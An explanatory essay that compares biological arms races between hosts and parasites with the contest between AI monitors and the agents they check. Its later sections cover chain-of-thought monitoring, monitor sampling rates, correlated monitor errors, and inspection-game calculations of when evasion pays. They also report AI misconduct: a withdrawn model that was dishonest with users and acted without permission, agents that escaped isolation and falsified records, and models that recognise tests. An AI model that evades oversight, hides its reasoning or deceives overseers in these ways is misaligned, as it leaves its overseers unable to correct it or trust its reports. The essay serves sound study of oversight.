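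According to the encyclopedia article *Red Queen hypothesis*, Van Valen's explanation was that species are in a zero-sum game. Each improvement in one species makes life harder for its competitors, which are also improving, so none gains a lasting advantage. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

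The blog post *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (rpg, 2010) notes that evolutionary geneticists later used Van Valen's idea for a slightly different purpose, to explain why sex evolved. Sexual reproduction gives offspring new combinations of genes, so parasites adapted to the parents may not be able to infect them. Van Valen's original version has largely been forgotten or superseded.

It is also unclear how often opponents keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. Two parties being opponents therefore does not show that they will keep adapting to each other.

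### Unequal stakes

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the standard account of arms races in their 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*. They argue that the side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other, and call this the life-dinner principle, after a fable of Aesop's. The rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

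Suppose, for example, that a rabbit has no more offspring if it loses a chase, while a fox that loses has 2% fewer. A heritable change that raises either animal's chance of winning by one percentage point is then worth 1% of future offspring per chase to the rabbit, but only 0.02% to the fox.

However, each chase involves one rabbit and one fox. If there are 50 rabbits for every fox, the average fox is in 50 times as many chases as the average rabbit, and selection on the two is about equally strong. With ten rabbits per fox, selection is five times as strong on the rabbits. Biologists call the effect of numbers the rare-enemy principle, because animals that seldom meet a particular enemy are under little pressure to adapt to it. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, describe the outcome as a tug of war between the two principles.

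Parasites usually have more to lose than their hosts. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains that a parasite generally dies if the host's defences succeed, whereas an infected host generally just has fewer offspring.

But the side with more to lose does not always win. In early laboratory experiments with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and its viruses, coevolution stopped after half a cycle to one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is a new defence followed by a new way of infecting. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that the bacteria changed the surface molecules that the viruses attach to, and the viruses could not evolve a way round the change. Strong selection on the viruses did not help, because no variant arose that could infect the changed bacteria.

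### Time-shift experiments

An arms race is hard to recognise by watching the two sides compete. If parasites become better at infecting and hosts become better at resisting at the same rate, the infection rate stays the same, as it would if neither side were evolving.

A time-shift experiment avoids this problem by testing hosts against parasites from their past, present and future. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that this holds one side constant, so its later adaptations cannot hide changes in the other. The method requires organisms that researchers can store and revive, such as the many microbes that survive freezing.

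When an arms race escalates, parasites from a host population's future infect it best and parasites from its past infect it worst. When the arms race cycles, the infection rate rises and falls as the time gap between host and parasite widens, because parasites do well whenever the host types they are adapted to are common.

Distinguishing escalation from fluctuation requires comparisons over a long enough period. *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen* followed a bacterium that protects its host and a pathogenic bacterium that it suppresses. Protective bacteria from the eighth round of the experiment suppressed the pathogen better than those from the fifth, which looks like escalation. But those from the fourth round also did better than those from the fifth, so different protective types were probably becoming more and less common over time.

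### Bacteria and viruses over sixty rounds

The best-known laboratory arms race is between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. In *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, Buckling and Rainey (2002) let the two evolve together and tested the virus against bacteria from earlier, the same and later points in the experiment. Over time, the bacteria resisted a wider range of viruses and the viruses infected a wider range of bacteria.

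In a later experiment, researchers kept the same bacterium and virus together for sixty rounds. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review, says that escalation gave way to cycling as the disadvantages of resistance grew. Bacteria and viruses that can deal with many opponents tend to be weaker in other respects than their ancestors.

In the wild, cycling can be visible within months. The same review describes a study that collected viruses monthly for six months from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees. The viruses were best at infecting bacteria from the same month or the recent past, and worse at infecting older bacteria. If the viruses had simply been improving, they would have infected the older bacteria at least as well.

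### Water fleas from pond mud

Pond mud can preserve both sides of an arms race for decades. The water flea *Daphnia magna* produces dormant eggs, and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects it, forms spores. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers 2 centimetres thick (*Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, 2007). Each layer covered two to four years, and the oldest was at most about 39 years old.

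The researchers hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above. After about three and a half weeks, they counted how many fleas were infected.

| Parasites came from | Average infection rate |
|---|---|
| The layer below (the fleas' past) | 55% |
| The same layer | 65% |
| The layer above (the fleas' future) | 57% |

The parasites had adapted to the fleas of their own time, and they lost that advantage within a few years. Parasites from the same layer as the fleas infected more of them than past parasites did in 10 of 13 comparisons, and more than future parasites did in 11. If the parasites had been steadily improving, those from the future would have infected the most fleas.

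The evidence is mixed. The researchers found a clear difference in the first core, where they took three parasite samples per layer, but no consistent difference in the second, where they took only one.

The thickness of the mud layers also affects which parasites appear to infect best, because each layer may contain 10 to 20 generations. Decaestecker and colleagues simulated a simple system in which each type of parasite infects only the type of host it matches. Parasites from slightly later than the hosts did best, because they had had time to catch up. Parasites from the same period as the hosts did best only when the researchers averaged over about 11 generations. Averaging over still more generations hid the cycle altogether.

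The parasites' infectivity did not rise over the whole period, but their spore production rose steadily, and the fleas they infected had steadily fewer offspring. One side can therefore cycle in one trait while escalating in another, so an arms race may follow more than one course at once.

### Hillis's sorting networks

In software, researchers can decide exactly what selection rewards. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that put 16 numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are the wrong way round. Shorter networks are better, and the best one designed by hand had needed 60 steps.

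Hillis gave every network the 32 opening steps that most of the best designs share and filled in the rest at random. He scored the 65,536 networks in each generation by how many test sequences they sorted correctly. The better half produced the next generation through mutation and recombination. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network needed 65 steps.

After the first few generations, the tests were too easy. Almost every network passed most of them, so the scores gave little basis for selecting one network over another. The population also settled on reasonable solutions that it could improve only by getting worse first.

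So Hillis let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test sequences, and selection favoured parasites whose sequences the networks failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it became more common, which stopped any one imperfect design from taking over for long. The best network from these runs needed 61 steps, and each network had to take fewer tests per generation.

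This improvement does not depend on which tests the network was run on. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen numbers, and there are only 65,536 such sequences to check. Hillis called his results preliminary, however. He said the runs with parasites were consistently better, but compared only the best network of each kind.

Evolving tests can also become so hard that every network fails them. The networks and tests then disengage, because selection has no differences between networks to act on. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes reducing the "virulence" of the parasites, here the tests, so that a test scores higher for beating most of the networks it faces than for beating all of them. Some networks then still do better than others, and selection can favor them. The paper tested this on sorting networks too, and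 the results suggested that it can help.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

Some arms races among programs occur without one variant leaving more copies than another. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders' team gained a point when all its members were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards. A single neural network controlled every agent on both sides, and training adjusted that network to earn more reward.

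The rewards did not mention boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both.

| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
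| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected that locking the ramps would be the last stage. Agents could ride a box because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground, even while holding the box beneath them.

This looks like escalation because the hiders added to their old strategy instead of returning to it. But their reward kept falling even after they learned to lock every box, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

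Baker and colleagues also tested whether skills learned in hide-and-seek helped agents learn other tasks, including navigation and construction. On several of these, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or scored higher than the comparison agents, but the differences were not drastic. Because the tests measured transfer to new problems, they do not show how the hiders would have done against seekers with an unfamiliar strategy.

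### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

A more recent experiment, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), did test programs against unfamiliar opponents. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors run in the same computer memory and try to crash one another. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code or its own. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and suggested changes to them.

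Selection favoured warriors that survived and outlasted the others. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors shared a fixed amount of credit equally. If one of two warriors crashed halfway through, the other finished with three times as much credit.

The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors that people had written. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones, but on average each could beat or tie only 27.9%. Most had adapted to one opponent and did badly against the rest.

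They then ran the process in rounds, evolving a new warrior against earlier winners in each round. They repeated this from 96 different starting points and measured the share of 317 unfamiliar human-written warriors that each winner could beat or tie. On average, that share rose over the rounds. One of the stronger warriors beat 80% of the human-written programs.

In some runs, each new warrior faced only the previous winner, while in others it faced up to ten earlier winners. The longer history produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But warriors became more general on average even when they faced only the last winner, so a lineage can cycle against its own ancestors and still improve against outsiders.

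Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes and wings, which evolved independently in different groups of animals. The tendency was weak and showed up only across many runs.

Improvement slowed over time, partly by design, because each new winner made up a smaller share of a growing set of opponents. The earlier winners also stayed fixed. If both sides had still been evolving, an opponent could have found and exploited a weakness in the latest warrior.

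### When improvement lasts

Much depends on whether old opponents are still around. Take a host that can resist today's parasites and could also keep an older defence, at the cost of 3% of its offspring. Every host meets one parasite, and an infection halves its number of offspring. If a share $x$ of the parasites are of the old type, a host without the old defence loses $x/2$ of its offspring on average. Keeping the defence pays only if

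$$\frac{x}{2} > 0.03$$

or in other words if more than 6% of parasites are of the old type. When they become rarer than that, selection removes the defence, and the old parasites can return. The result is cycling. If they stay more common, hosts accumulate defences and the arms race escalates.

The calculation also suggests that defences that reduce fitness less favour escalation. If the old defence reduced fitness by only 1%, it would be worth keeping as long as at least 2% of parasites were of the old type. Experiments support this. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) reports that bacteria and viruses shifted from cycling to escalation when given more nutrients. Resistance tends to reduce bacteria's fitness less when food is plentiful.

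More frequent encounters should have a similar effect. If only half the hosts ever met a parasite, the break-even share would double to 12%. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) grew bacteria and viruses in soil. They found that mixing the populations, which brings more bacteria into contact with viruses, also turned cycling into escalation.

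An improvement needs time to spread before conditions change. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* describes an experiment that moved bacteria and viruses back and forth between rich and poor conditions. When conditions changed quickly, new types had trouble taking over the population, and the arms race slowed.

When programs compete, researchers can keep old opponents in the contest for as long as they like. In *Digital Red Queen*, a warrior that faced ten earlier winners had to remain able to beat them, while one that faced only the latest winner did not. The hide-and-seek agents had no archive of old opponents, but the ramps stayed in their world, so hiders that stopped locking them up would probably have lost to seekers that could still use them to climb.

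Keeping old opponents is not enough if they no longer separate good variants from better ones, as Hillis's fixed tests show. Selection also requires enough different variants. When Kumar and colleagues removed the part of their method that kept the warriors varied, each round produced weaker warriors. Baker and colleagues likewise saw fewer new strategies when they varied the hide-and-seek world less.

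Escalation may not continue forever, even under good conditions. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* points to increasingly severe fitness trade-offs and physical limits, and in the *Pseudomonas* experiment such trade-offs eventually turned escalation into cycling. Programs do not face the same biological trade-offs, but a warrior still has to fit its defences into limited code and running time.

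## Monitors and evaders: what the arms-race model gets right and wrong

Water fleas and their parasites cannot escape their arms race, because a flea that resists infection has more offspring and a parasite that overcomes that resistance produces more spores. Every encounter therefore affects the next generation on both sides. In the AI case, a monitor is a person or system that checks agents for misconduct, and an evader is an agent whose misconduct tends to go undetected, whether or not it intends this. AI companies can keep a monitor's findings from affecting later agents. If nobody uses a finding to train, release or retire a model, and no agent learns of it, the next agents will be as easy to catch as the last.

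An arms race therefore requires detection to influence later agents. That influence can come through training, through decisions about which models to release, or through an agent's own inference that somebody is watching. Only training and release decisions resemble selection.

### How detection can change later agents

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviours that led to high scores more likely. If a monitor's verdict counts towards the score, training can teach the model to hide misconduct as well as to avoid it. Behaviours compete during training much as variants do in evolution, although no agent reproduces, and every copy of the finished model inherits the behaviours that were reinforced.

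Release decisions are selection in the ordinary sense, because they determine which variants get copied. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how closely a model keeps to what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base model, so the cancellation removed one variant but not the base model it came from.

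Testing increases the share of remaining faults that are hard to detect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a serious fault, and the tests catch it 95% of the time in 80 of them but only 20% of the time in the other 20. On average, 4 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 pass, along with the 900 sound models. Models with hard-to-detect faults rise from a fifth of the faulty models to four-fifths, but fall from 2% to 1.7% of all models. Their share of all models would keep falling in later rounds unless they were copied over 25% more than sound models.

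Companies can also select for agents that are easier to oversee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. The company has since proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. This would favour models that are easier to oversee only to the extent that the tests measure this accurately.

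Training and release decisions overlap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A monitor's findings can therefore influence a model even if they don't count toward its score. If developers kept modifying a run until the warnings stopped, they would be selecting for models that trigger no warnings, and some of those models might just be better at hiding misconduct.

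An agent that infers somebody is watching can change its behavior without any selection. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that was told not to use code in a hypothetical task. The model first raised the possibility that nobody would know, then noted that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey. No selection took place, because a single instance made this decision within one task, in response to the mere possibility of inspection.

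### Keeping monitors out of training

Much current monitoring relies on the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave, because training rewards the final answer and affects the reasoning only indirectly. If a grader also reads the reasoning, training affects the reasoning directly as well.

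On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under one of them, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. Monitors may still read it and alert staff, but what they find does not affect the reward. The farmers whose weeding made barnyard grass resemble rice could not separate detection from selection in this way, because they removed the weeds they spotted from the breeding population. Harris's theorem on deception also depends on a link between evaluation and selection, since selection can favour deception only if deceiving evaluators adds to a program's fitness.

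Developers have had difficulty hiding models' reasoning from the graders that score them in training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some of its graders had seen this reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

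OpenAI concluded that these accidents probably had little effect, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. Neither the graders' scores nor OpenAI's general measure of monitorability had changed much. But the reviewer showed how this evidence could miss a narrow kind of damage. In his example, a model's reasoning mentions power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marks down only those. Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to leave such aims out of its reasoning, and a general measure would not register the change. He put the probability that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

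The size of the run matters because many weak effects can add up. The reviewer estimated that if access to the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, 100 million attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 attempts would if access accounted for all the variation. OpenAI does not publish the size of its runs, so outsiders cannot finish the calculation.

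He also pointed out that training can affect a model's reasoning in ways the rule about graders doesn't prevent. Rewarding a model's answers can change its reasoning as a side effect. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, and the new models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. He thought these effects could easily matter more than the accidental grading.

Models can also become harder to monitor without any feedback from detection. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over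 its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* was more reassuring, finding that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. The two results are compatible because the OpenAI paper measured how well monitors could predict a model's behaviour, while the later work measured abilities that might eventually make such prediction harder. Both abilities can develop without an opponent. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term, and keeping monitors out of training would not stop them.

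Developers can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The reward does not involve a monitor, so the model has no verdict to adapt to. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, including training against a monitor in one case. Another option, from OpenAI's earlier research, is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. It can match a larger model that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, but it needs extra computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

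### An inspection game

Game theory offers a simple model of a monitor and an agent that respond to each other. The payoffs here are illustrative. The agent gains 1 if it evades a rule undetected, loses 9 if it is caught, and gets nothing if it complies. The developer loses 1 for each inspection and gains 20 for each evasion it catches.

Let $p$ be the share of occasions on which the developer inspects and $q$ the share on which agents evade. The average gain from evading, compared with complying, is

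$$(1-p) - 9p = 1 - 10p$$

and the average gain from inspecting, compared with not inspecting, is $20q - 1$. Both are zero when $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 5%. At that point, called an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own rate.

In this model, each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so heavier penalties reduce inspections but not evasion. If the agent's loss rises from 9 to 19, developers respond by halving the inspection rate to 5%, and evasion stays at 5%. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, cuts evasion to 2.5%.

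Biologists would ask how the two populations reach the equilibrium. In the standard replicator model, a strategy spreads in proportion to how much better it does than its population's average. With $\dot q$ and $\dot p$ as the rates of change of evasion and inspection,

$$\dot q = q(1-q)(1-10p), \qquad \dot p = p(1-p)(20q-1)$$

Evasion grows whenever inspection is below 10%, and inspection grows whenever evasion is above 5%. The two rates circle the equilibrium without settling there, because $q(1-q)^{19}\,p(1-p)^{9}$ stays constant as they change. The table shows one cycle that starts with evasion at twice its equilibrium rate.

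| Evasion | Inspection | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Inspection rises, and evasion starts to fall |
| 5% | 19% | Evasion keeps falling, and inspection starts to fall too |
| 2% | 10% | Inspection keeps falling, and evasion starts to recover |
| 5% | 4% | Evasion keeps rising, and inspection starts to recover |

Evasion still averages 5% and inspection 10% over a full cycle. A fall in evasion from 10% to 2% would be only half of the cycle, but an observer who saw it might think the monitors were winning.

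Agents that plan do not have to follow the circle. If inspection dropped to 4%, evading would bring an average gain of 0.6, and agents that learned of the drop could all start evading at once. Evasion would then jump from 5% to 100% before any agent had left an extra copy. The agents on the Hugging Face message board changed course about as quickly.

Planning can also help the developer. If it commits to inspecting 11% of the time, and agents believe it, evading brings an average loss of 0.1 and every agent that plans will comply. The developer then pays for inspections that find nothing and is tempted to cut them, as the chief executive in Hendrycks's story did. The commitment also fails against an agent that has nothing to lose from being caught, which no inspection rate would deter. This may be true of an instance that will end with its task whether or not it is caught.

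In practice, monitors can check some activity more thoroughly than the rest. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended a system that runs automated checks requiring little computing power on every small piece of text a model produces and refers suspicious activity to more thorough checks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

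Because the initial checks may miss unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they do not flag to the next stage, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. On its own, a 5% check would deter a planning agent only if its loss from being caught were more than 19 times its gain from evading. The sample is better suited to finding behavior repeated across instances. A single act that the initial checks miss has a 5% chance of reaching the next stage, but if 100 instances each commit one such act, the chance that at least one is sent on is 99.4%.

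### Where organisms are the wrong comparison

An agent can adapt to a monitor that neither it nor any of its ancestors has encountered. The Hugging Face agents falsified their records to get past a check that did not exist, so feedback from that check could not have shaped their behaviour. Keeping real monitors out of training would avoid rewarding such concealment but would not prevent it.

Agents that anticipate being tested can still behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it might be checked or assessed. *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, and their experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that scored better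 on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained informative.

According to the same source, a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. This resembles the Red Queen's race, in which water fleas evolved resistance because parasites selected for it. But models may get better at recognising tests simply as a side effect of getting better at noticing inconsistencies of every kind.

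Developers could tell these explanations apart with a time-shift experiment. They are better equipped to run one than the biologists who dug up pond mud, because they can store every old model and monitor exactly. They would train one lineage using its monitors' findings and another without them, then test both against an old monitor. If both lineages became equally good at evading it, feedback from detection would not explain the improvement.

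Monitors can improve by redesign. OpenAI replayed the behaviour from the July attack with its current monitors running. According to Diario TI, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the point when the real attack breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. The replay also tested new defences against an old attack, which is the easiest comparison in a time-shift experiment. A real escape in September is better evidence, because it was new to the monitors. They detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

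A developer can also withdraw an entire lineage. Higher stakes speed up a side's adaptation only if some of its members survive. A parasite under heavy pressure usually leaves a few resistant survivors, but a model its developer withdraws completely leaves none. GPT-6.1 Astra is a less complete case of withdrawal, because any fault that came from its base model could reappear in the next models OpenAI trains from that base.

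Perhaps the greatest difference is that a monitor and the agent it checks may be copies of the same model. A parasite's improvement does not improve its host's defences, but improving a language model can make it both a better agent and a better monitor. This helps oversight keep up with capability. However, a monitor that shares the agent's model may miss exactly the mistakes the agent tends to make.

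### Mixed rice fields and mixed monitors

Farmers face a similar problem when they plant a single variety of a crop, since a disease that can infect one plant can infect them all. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports an unusually large test of the common remedy, planting a mix of varieties, against rice blast, the major disease of rice. Farmers in China's Yunnan Province planted mixed varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and the researchers compared these fields with single-variety plots.

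According to Rice Today, the mixtures combined valuable but blast-susceptible glutinous rice with resistant hybrid rice. Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe than when they grew alone, and their yield was 89% higher. ECHOcommunity reports that farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the experiment. Less disease was probably not the only cause of the higher yield, because the glutinous plants were taller and may have caught more light in a mixed field.

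A mixture of rice varieties slows a disease because many of the spores land on plants they cannot infect. In a uniform field, each infected plant might infect three others. If only a quarter of the plants within reach are susceptible, it infects 0.75 on average and the outbreak shrinks. Monitors would correspond to the rice varieties, and a form of misconduct that one monitor misses would correspond to the disease. The misconduct could spread through every task that monitor checks, but not through tasks where another monitor catches it.

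Using several monitors only works if they miss different things. ECHOcommunity notes that some of the rice variety combinations the researchers identified did not control blast. If a developer runs two monitors and investigates whenever either raises an alarm, an evasion escapes investigation only when both miss it. If each monitor misses 20% of evasions and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$.

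| Correlation between misses | Evasions that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.68 | 15% |
| 1 | 20% |

A correlation of 0.68 is realistic for copies of one model, at least when they answer forecasting questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average of 0.679 between the errors of agents built from the same model. The number of independent forecasters that $N$ such agents are worth is

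$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

which comes to about 1.4 for ten agents. It can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.5, so a thousand copies would hardly improve on ten. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Using a different model as the monitor helps less than one might hope. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A fair measure of similarity therefore has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

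$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, $k$ would be 0.5, halfway between independence and identical performance. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence.

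In the study, nine models judged other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, which would make it harder to find a different but equally capable monitor.

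Other measurements also show correlated errors between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same company and between larger models, and concluded that using several models is not a complete solution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions.

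That last result probably overstates how much the models' flaws overlap. When an event with a 30% chance happens, every good forecaster will have given it a probability of about 30%, so even flawless forecasters will make errors in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple calculation of chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. How similar the models appear depends on the baseline, models and questions that researchers choose.

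None of these studies measured whether monitors miss the same misconduct. Shared errors on exam questions and forecasts are a reason to expect it, but to find out, a developer would need to run its monitors on the same set of known evasions and count the ones they all miss. Plant breeders likewise have to test a mixture against the disease itself. Developers may also have to create differences between monitors deliberately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety without a specific effort.

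Two monitors are more likely to differ if they look at different evidence than if they are both language models reading the same transcript. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers that start with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the agent's conduct and an agent that investigates it. Diario TI reports that in sensitive cases a further stage compares the transcript with network logs. But the later layers mostly see what the probes have flagged, so they cannot make up for what the probes miss outside the random 5%.

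OpenAI has also added outside reviewers. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, while Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. Their methods differ more than those of two language models would. But all four depend on OpenAI for access, so they could all miss anything the company failed to record.
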